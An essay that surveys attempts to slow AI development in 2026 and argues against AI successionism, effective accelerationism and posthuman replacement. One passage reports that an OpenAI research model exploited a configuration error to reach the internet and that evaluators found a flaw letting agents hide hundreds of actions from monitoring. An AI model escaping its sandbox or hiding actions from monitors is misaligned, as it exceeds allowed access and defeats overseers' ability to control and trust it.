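Competition has not driven people to use every technology they could. Scientists have been able to edit the genes of human embryos since the mid-2010s. Such edits would change both the child and the child's descendants. Most countries with rules on the subject forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had produced twin girls from edited embryos. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to copy him.

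Several things made this restraint easier. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can screen embryos instead of editing them. A country that edited its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage, so its rivals had little reason to hurry. The work also requires trained specialists and a clinic, and both can lose their licences.

Restraint has been harder where the advantage is military. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors can monitor the plants that make bomb fuel, and some countries gave up the idea of building a bomb because an ally promised to defend them. But most countries that already had the bomb kept it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for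 years.

AI resembles nuclear weapons more than embryo editing because it offers large advantages. Those advantages also come quickly, and companies can sell the results, which makes restraint even harder. Anyone can copy a finished model, and a training run is easier to hide than a nuclear test. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres filled with chips from very few suppliers, which gives governments something to inspect.

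More than two dozen researchers proposed using this bottleneck in October 2026. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The plan is promising because it relies on a few factories rather than on the good intentions of every developer. The main difficulty is that many chips already in use would probably still work when the pause ended, so governments would have to control those too.

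### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its AI development by pausing some training for two weeks to improve security and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Meta was speeding up at the same time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that safety work needed time to catch up with what AI could do. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) identified competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as the obstacles to acting on this agreement.

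Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

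Instead of a law, the government offered a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The accord seems to have no legal force, so a company that breaks it may be embarrassed but can't be fined. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. He has also refused to slow its development and, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

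On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

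He therefore wants a law that applies to every leading developer. The law would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the authorities halt unsafe training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If each generation took six months to build and the wait added three, then in three years companies would produce four generations instead of six. The actual effect would be smaller, since companies could work with older models during the wait. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

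Critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic released new products on 9 November. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to the front to set a good example also makes the others race.

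The pauses show that a developer can stop despite competition. They are weak evidence that developers could stop for long, since they lasted days or weeks, mostly served to fix security problems, and ended when the company was satisfied. A delay that outsiders verified, and that a company kept to while a rival overtook it, would be much stronger evidence. No government has yet imposed penalties that would keep rivals from overtaking a company that pauses. Nautilus reports that the United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation.

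Slower training also wouldn't stop firms from replacing staff with the models they already have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules on how people use AI, such as human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. They admit that these rules sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which gives firms a reason to evade them and puts countries that adopt them at a disadvantage.

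That disadvantage varies by activity. A factory that insists on human workers may lose customers to a cheaper one abroad. Courts, elections and most police work are sheltered from foreign competition, so a country can keep human judges without losing its cases to a country with faster machines. People therefore have a better chance of keeping control over their governments than of keeping all their present jobs, provided they make the rules while governments still need their consent.

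## Whether replacement by machines could be good

Some computer scientists and entrepreneurs think governments should let machines displace people even if they could prevent it. No forecast can show that this view, called successionism, is right, so it has to be argued for separately. Some successionists want people to hand over control of the future but go on living in it, while others accept that people may die out. A good argument for handing over control does not necessarily justify extinction.

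Estimates of how many people think replacement by machines would be good rest on impressions, not surveys. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the number is small but that they hold very influential positions, according to Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that this is not a fringe view.

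But people can attend a talk without agreeing with it. Former congressman Brad Carson told the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and the organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. If the organiser was right, successionism is still unpopular elsewhere.

### Machines as our children

Moravec looked forward to a "post-biological" age in which "the children of our minds" would flourish, as Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him. Sutton, who expects succession on the basis of his four premises, also compares machines to children. Landymore reports that Sutton asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Sutton sees nothing sacred about humanity and thinks it would be acceptable for people to go if they were keeping the universe from being as good as it could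 be.

The comparison with children is fair for machines with feelings, since an owner would need a good reason to switch off a machine that could suffer or wanted to go on living. But parents limit their children's freedom to harm others, and the police and courts can restrain those children as adults. Parents also accept that their children will outlive them, which is very different from accepting that their children may kill them. Truthdig quotes Sutton as writing that machines may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist, an attitude few parents would take toward a violent son.

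A company that builds a successor to humanity also differs from a couple who have a child, because the couple take on most of the risk themselves, while the company takes a risk on behalf of more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom had no say in it.

Moravec's robots would at least inherit human culture. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he did not mind if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Preserving a culture is worth something, but most people are glad that Latin poetry outlived the Roman Empire because someone still reads it. Whether a machine that has absorbed the poems counts as a reader or merely stores them depends on whether it experiences anything.

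### From "next step" to "better"

The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Page reportedly called it the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Tegmark was a guest at the party and is describing the conversation from memory, so his account may not represent Page's reasons fairly.

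Tegmark's own scheme gives one meaning of "next step". David Shapiro (2026) summarises it in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*: most organisms (Life 1.0) can adapt only by evolving, people (Life 2.0) can also learn, and machines (Life 3.0) could redesign their hardware as well as their software. Each stage is more adaptable than the one before, but that does not make it better. Influenza viruses, for example, change much faster than whales, but this is not a reason for them to replace whales.

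Something can be natural without being desirable. The philosopher David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Evolution produced parental love, but also wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive. T. H. Huxley, a prominent defender of Darwin, argued in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", which includes the struggle for existence, not by imitating it.

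A successionist can make the argument valid by adding a value judgement, such as that more intelligence is always better. But evolution then no longer supports the conclusion, because if more intelligence is always better, it would be better even if evolution favoured stupidity. The successionist has to defend the added judgement separately.

Even if machines were certain to replace humans, that would not make the replacement good. If fighting them would waste lives, that would be a practical reason not to resist. Everyone dies eventually, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to stop treating the sick. If replacement is not certain, telling people they cannot stop it may help bring it about.

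### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that tries to draw its values from physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from his newsletter, sets out the reasoning:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy, which is energy that can do work, and to turn it into entropy, roughly speaking disorder.
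2. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all forms of this process.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help it along.

Verdon's movement has no particular loyalty to biological life. It expects that intelligence will need non-biological materials to spread to the stars, where most of the free energy is.

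The physics in the first step is real, but weaker than the argument requires. It comes partly from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance that a microscopic process runs forwards with the chance that it runs backwards. In a simple case, where the process releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T*, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

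If *Q* is ten times *kT*, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. But the formula compares a process only with its own reverse, not with other processes. A dry log, for example, can lie in a shed for years even though burning it would release a lot of heat. The physicist Jeremy England has argued that, under some conditions, matter driven by an external energy source settles into arrangements that absorb and release that energy well. His work does not show that the universe favours smarter civilisations.

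Producing entropy is also a poor goal, because it would favor burning things, even valuable ones such as library books. A person at rest gives off about 1.4 watts of heat per kilogram of body weight, some 7,000 times as much as the Sun does per kilogram, which fits the idea that life is especially good at using up free energy. But firewood that burns in an hour gives off about 4,000 watts per kilogram, nearly 3,000 times as much as a person.

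The e/acc argument avoids this result by changing its terms. It starts with civilisations that turn free energy into entropy and ends with civilisations that turn free energy into "utility". Physicists can measure entropy but not utility, because what counts as useful depends on what someone wants. The change introduces a value judgement that thermodynamics doesn't support.

A reader commenting below the *Notes* makes the same objection with a story. A doctor could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, saying that her death is the will of the universe and that the nutrients in her body will nourish younger living things. Even if all his science is right, she would be justified in finding another doctor.

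E/acc argues for free markets without relying on the will of the universe. It cites Fisher's theorem as a reason to protect variety, and concludes that regulation slows progress by making everything more alike. This argument has some merit, since regulators often know less than the people experimenting. But the theorem is about leaving more copies, which need not make anyone better off. And if one kind of machine displaced everything else, there would be less variety, so anyone who values variety has a reason to want people to survive.

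E/acc has wealthy admirers. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen listed some of its thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. But someone can support e/acc because it favours fast growth and light regulation without wanting machines to replace people.

### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur who organised the New York symposium, has tried to specify what kind of machine should replace people. As quoted in Shaun Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he defines a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently)" moral value. He expects people to fade out soon after artificial general intelligence arrives. He does not think people will have much control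 over this, but he hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

In using the word "subsequently", Faggella assumes that moral value follows from capability, which is what he needs to show. People do not usually think it does. A brilliant surgeon has no greater right to life than her patients, and an able tyrant is worse than an incompetent one. Capability makes an agent better at reaching its goals, so the value of capability depends on those goals.

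At the symposium, Faggella instead compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. In his account, the value lies in experience, and capability matters only because it helps experience spread. The two accounts agree about a machine that is both capable and conscious, but differ about one that is capable but feels nothing.

Others care most about variety. Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, said on Faggella's interview series The Trajectory that losing our species would be less of a tragedy than missing the chance to seed a far more diverse future. According to the episode's title, he thinks people should step aside if their successors are conscious.

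These values rank possible futures differently:

| Future | If experience matters | If capability matters | If variety matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of conscious machine | Good | Good | Good |
| One enormous mind in constant bliss | Good | Good | Poor |
| Many kinds of machine that feel nothing | Worthless | Good | Good |
| One unfeeling machine that fills the galaxy with paperclips | Worthless | Good | Poor |
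| People and animals with present technology | Good, on a small scale | Poor | Good, on a small scale |

Variety is also hard to defend as an ultimate value. Kolmogorov complexity, one measure of how complicated something is, is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A short program can print a million repetitions of the same digit, but probably no short program can print the results of a million coin tosses. By this measure, random noise is more complicated than any novel of the same length. Anyone who values variety must therefore mean variety of some worthwhile kind, and has to explain what makes it worthwhile.

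Kevin Kelly gives a better answer to that question in *What Technology Wants*, where he argues for more technology. He asks readers to imagine Mozart born before the piano or Van Gogh before cheap oil paint. He suspects that children alive today have talents that nobody will discover because the right tools do not exist yet. He concludes that people have a duty to increase the possibilities open to others.

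This is an attractive reason to invent things, but it makes technology valuable for what it allows people to do. Without people, no child would get the chance to play a new instrument. Conscious machines might have talents of their own, and the argument would then apply to them too. But it would be a reason to create more opportunities for everyone, not to remove the people who already have some.

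### If the successors felt nothing

If machines cured every disease, settled the galaxy and wrote symphonies, but had no more conscious experience than a pocket calculator, many people would consider that future empty. Being replaced by machines without experience seems to be the most serious risk in succession, even for someone with no special attachment to humans, because the loss would be permanent and no one would be left to notice it.

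Some philosophers have thought that things can be good without anyone experiencing them. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and judged it better for the beautiful one to exist. A successionist who agreed could value unfeeling machines for their knowledge or their works. But Moore had changed his mind by 1912, when he wrote that nothing seemed to be good in itself unless it contained some feeling.

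*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* dismisses the danger of "zombie" intelligences on the grounds that they would lose out in competition with conscious ones. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a conscious one does but feels nothing. Competition acts only on behaviour, so it would not favour conscious beings over zombies of this kind. If "zombie" instead means an unconscious machine that behaves differently from a conscious being, it might do worse, but nobody has shown which useful abilities require consciousness. People drive familiar routes and catch balls with little awareness of how they do it. Engineers may also find another way to produce whatever abilities consciousness gives animals.

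The writer Scott Alexander argues in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that anything clever enough to outcompete people will be conscious if consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, but that machines could outcompete people without it if only a few kinds of processing produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves and that present AI systems have nothing like them.

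Scientific theories do not yet settle whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it makes information available to many of its parts at once, which a computer could in principle do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and its supporters conclude that ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run. Asking the machine does not help much, because a language model trained on millions of human descriptions of feelings can produce similar ones whether or not it feels anything.

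### Why a successionist need not hurry

This uncertainty matters even to people who would welcome a conscious successor. Suppose a future with people is worth 1, one with conscious machines is worth 10, and one with unfeeling machines is worth 0, and there is an even chance that the machines are conscious.

- If people give way at once, the expected value is half of 10, which is 5.
- If they find out first and give way only to conscious machines, it is half of 10 plus half of 1, which is 5.5.
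- If people and machines both continue, the future is worth 11 if the machines are conscious and 1 if they are not, so the expected value is 6.

Finding out first is better than giving way at once unless the delay loses more than about 9% of the value. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued that, for someone who wants as much happiness as possible in the universe, reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. So e/acc's wish to go as fast as possible does not follow even from a strong desire to fill the universe with minds.

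Coexistence is the best outcome in the example, which assumes that people and machines do not compete for the same resources. They would compete on Earth, but the Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave the whole planet to people and lose almost nothing. A successionist who wants human extinction therefore has to explain why such a small gain would justify it. Someone who expects extinction anyway can reply that machines may take the Earth regardless of what would be best, but this prediction does not show that extinction would be good.

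### The charge of speciesism

Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital minds, according to a Business Insider story that Alexander quotes. The usual term, "speciesism", means giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer compared speciesism to racism because both rest on a biological category rather than a morally relevant difference.

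The charge is partly right. If a machine could feel pain as a dog does, containing silicon would be no reason to ignore its pain. A person who cared only about beings with human DNA would also have to say that an intelligent, gentle visitor from another planet did not matter.

But equal consideration does not support replacement, because it would require people to count a machine's interests alongside their own. To justify replacement, a successionist has to argue that machines would matter more than people. *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several ways they might. A machine capable of far greater happiness might deserve more weight if moral standing depends on pleasure, as might a far more rational machine if standing depends on rationality. A third approach bases standing on the ability to flourish in activities such as friendship.

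The argument from pleasure is a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more happiness out of everything than people do that giving it everything would maximise total happiness. If a machine gets 1,000 units of happiness from the energy that would give a person one, anyone who wants the largest total should give the machine the energy, even if the person dies. Nozick meant the utility monster as an objection to maximising total happiness, and most people would probably take it as one.

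The argument from rationality has a similar problem. People differ widely in their ability to reason, but few conclude that a professor's life is worth more than a bus driver's. A common answer is that everyone above a certain threshold of rationality has the same moral standing. On that view, a machine above the threshold would be our equal, however rational it was.

Shapiro, who used to believe in replacement, objects more generally that even if machines were superior to people in every way that matters, it would not follow that they should take over the cosmos. Similarly, wealthier and more patient parents have no right to take their neighbours' child.

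### Partiality, rights and consent

People can oppose replacement without claiming that humans are objectively special. Most people prefer their own children to other people's and do not think they must prove that their children are better. They would refuse to let strangers sterilise their relatives to replace them with kinder and happier people. In the same way, someone can want humanity to continue because humans are family, while admitting that an impartial judge might rate some machine more highly.

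People have also used partiality to defend racism and conquest, so its limits matter. A father may read bedtime stories only to his own children, but he may not injure someone else's child to get them a better school place. Partiality therefore gives people a good reason to refuse to disappear, but it does not entitle them to mistreat machines that can suffer.

A reply based on rights does not depend on loyalty to humans. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people, and they are conscious individuals with their own hopes. He bets that even Page would want people to fight back. He also asks whether Native Americans would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and that doing so would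 make them less superior than they thought.

This answer would also forbid people to exterminate a peaceful society of conscious robots. But it covers only replacement by force. Machines could also displace people through trade, falling birth rates and ordinary decisions to delegate, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, without killing or robbing anyone.

Consent deals with some of those cases. Most people would find it hard to object if everyone on Earth, well informed and under no pressure, decided to have no more children and leave the planet to machines. Real consent would be much harder to get. Even if 99% of people agreed, 80 million would still want to carry on. That is many times the number needed to found a new population, so a succession that respected their choice would not end in extinction. A vote would not solve the problem, because a majority's right to decide public matters,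 such as where a road goes, does not extend to whether the minority may have descendants.

People might also agree to each small step without agreeing to the result. Someone who lets an assistant answer letters, then manage money, then advise on how to vote has not chosen to give up control of the future. Consent to replacement would have to include a real chance to stop or go back.

Another view treats the interests of existing people as decisive. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. If so, nobody is harmed when billions of blissful machines are never built, but people who die to make room for them are harmed. The same reasoning gives no weight to the future humans who will never exist if people die out, so it supports protecting people now alive, and their hopes for their descendants, but does not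 show that the human species should last forever.

### The conditions for an acceptable successor

Alexander contrasts two stories of a future without humans. In one, AI systems live peacefully beside people, then spread through the galaxy with their own art, politics and philosophy, and remember humans fondly. In the other, a machine built to make paperclips kills everyone, turns the galaxy into paperclips and erases every trace of human history, all without feeling anything. He could accept something close to the first story but not the second, and expects the default outcome to fall between the two.

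He would be more willing to accept successors that were conscious, lived as separate individuals, had art and curiosity, and did not replace people by force. Some of these traits may not arise automatically. Any machine with a goal has a reason to study physics, because physics helps it reach that goal, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and a machine optimised for a single purpose might have nothing like it. Individuality is also uncertain, since millions of copies of one model might behave more like a single hive than like separate individuals.

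The list is sensible, but parts of it probably reflect human taste. An intelligent octopus might not care about music, and it would be odd to call its life worthless for that reason. Consciousness and the refusal to use force matter more than the other conditions, because nobody would benefit from the replacement if the machines weren't conscious, and machines that used force would wrong the people they replaced.

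Alexander argues that making a successor worth having takes much the same work as making one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. A successionist therefore has good reason to support research on controlling and understanding AI, because people who can't tell whether a machine is honest also can't tell whether it would be a worthy successor.

On The Trajectory, Joseph Carlsmith proposed a different kind of successor, a civilisation that grows wiser rather than a single machine. AI systems would help people think more clearly about what is good. This leaves open what people will eventually become, and the present generation would not have to make a permanent choice based on its current understanding. However, the proposal works only if the AI systems help people reason and do not simply persuade them.

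### Enhanced people as successors

Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label draws attention away from a wider wish in Silicon Valley to replace our species with posthumans. Many who oppose succession by independent machines still hope to upload their minds or merge with AI. Torres calls both them and those who favor independent machines pro-extinctionist, and says the two groups disagree mainly over whether the successors should be transformed people or new machines.

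One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive and signed up with a company that hopes to digitise customers' brains after death. Another is Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he also sees risks in such copies. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

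These examples support the claim that interest in posthumans extends well beyond declared successionists, but they do not show that these people want extinction. Torres distinguishes the coexistence view, that posthumans should live alongside ordinary people, from the replacement view, and argues that coexistence is implausible because posthumans would see people as useless and in the way. That prediction may be right, but someone who hopes for coexistence and misjudges its chances has made a dangerous mistake, which is different from wanting everyone else to disappear.

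Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for the group of beliefs behind this wish, which includes transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance people. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether a label for such a loosely connected group is informative. The label covers people who would disagree about replacement. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, for example, quotes the Australian philosopher Toby Ord as saying that humanity's full potential would probably involve becoming something beyond present humanity. He values people for their ability to flourish, not for belonging to *Homo sapiens*. By that standard, a change of species would be a loss only if people flourished less afterwards.

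Gradual change differs morally from replacement because it doesn't require any generation to die early. Our distant ancestors were not human, but each generation raised the next and could recognise its children as its own. If enhancement worked like that, *Homo sapiens* might eventually end without anyone losing a life or a family. The argument is weaker if the change takes decades instead of hundreds of thousands of years, or if only a few people can afford it. A biologist at the New York gathering told Samuel that only a select group would make it through a merger with AI.

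Merging may also fail to keep people involved. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects the same of mergers with AI in general. People could still choose to merge for their own sake, but they could not count on their usefulness to keep them in charge.

Samuel agrees with the transhumanists that "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. She therefore finds Pope Leo's advice in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, that people should simply remain profoundly human, inadequate. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom she interviewed, calls the old formulation naive. Samuel wants a new humanism that can tell people which changes to accept and which to refuse.

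She starts from the claim that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. This answers the demand that people justify their existence to the universe, since the universe does not want anything. The argument leaves open that machines could have value, because a conscious machine could be valuable to itself too. But it puts the burden of proof on anyone who would end existing lives for the sake of better ones. It also suggests judging an enhancement by whether the people who undergo it would still endorse it afterwards and whether those who decline it can continue to live well.
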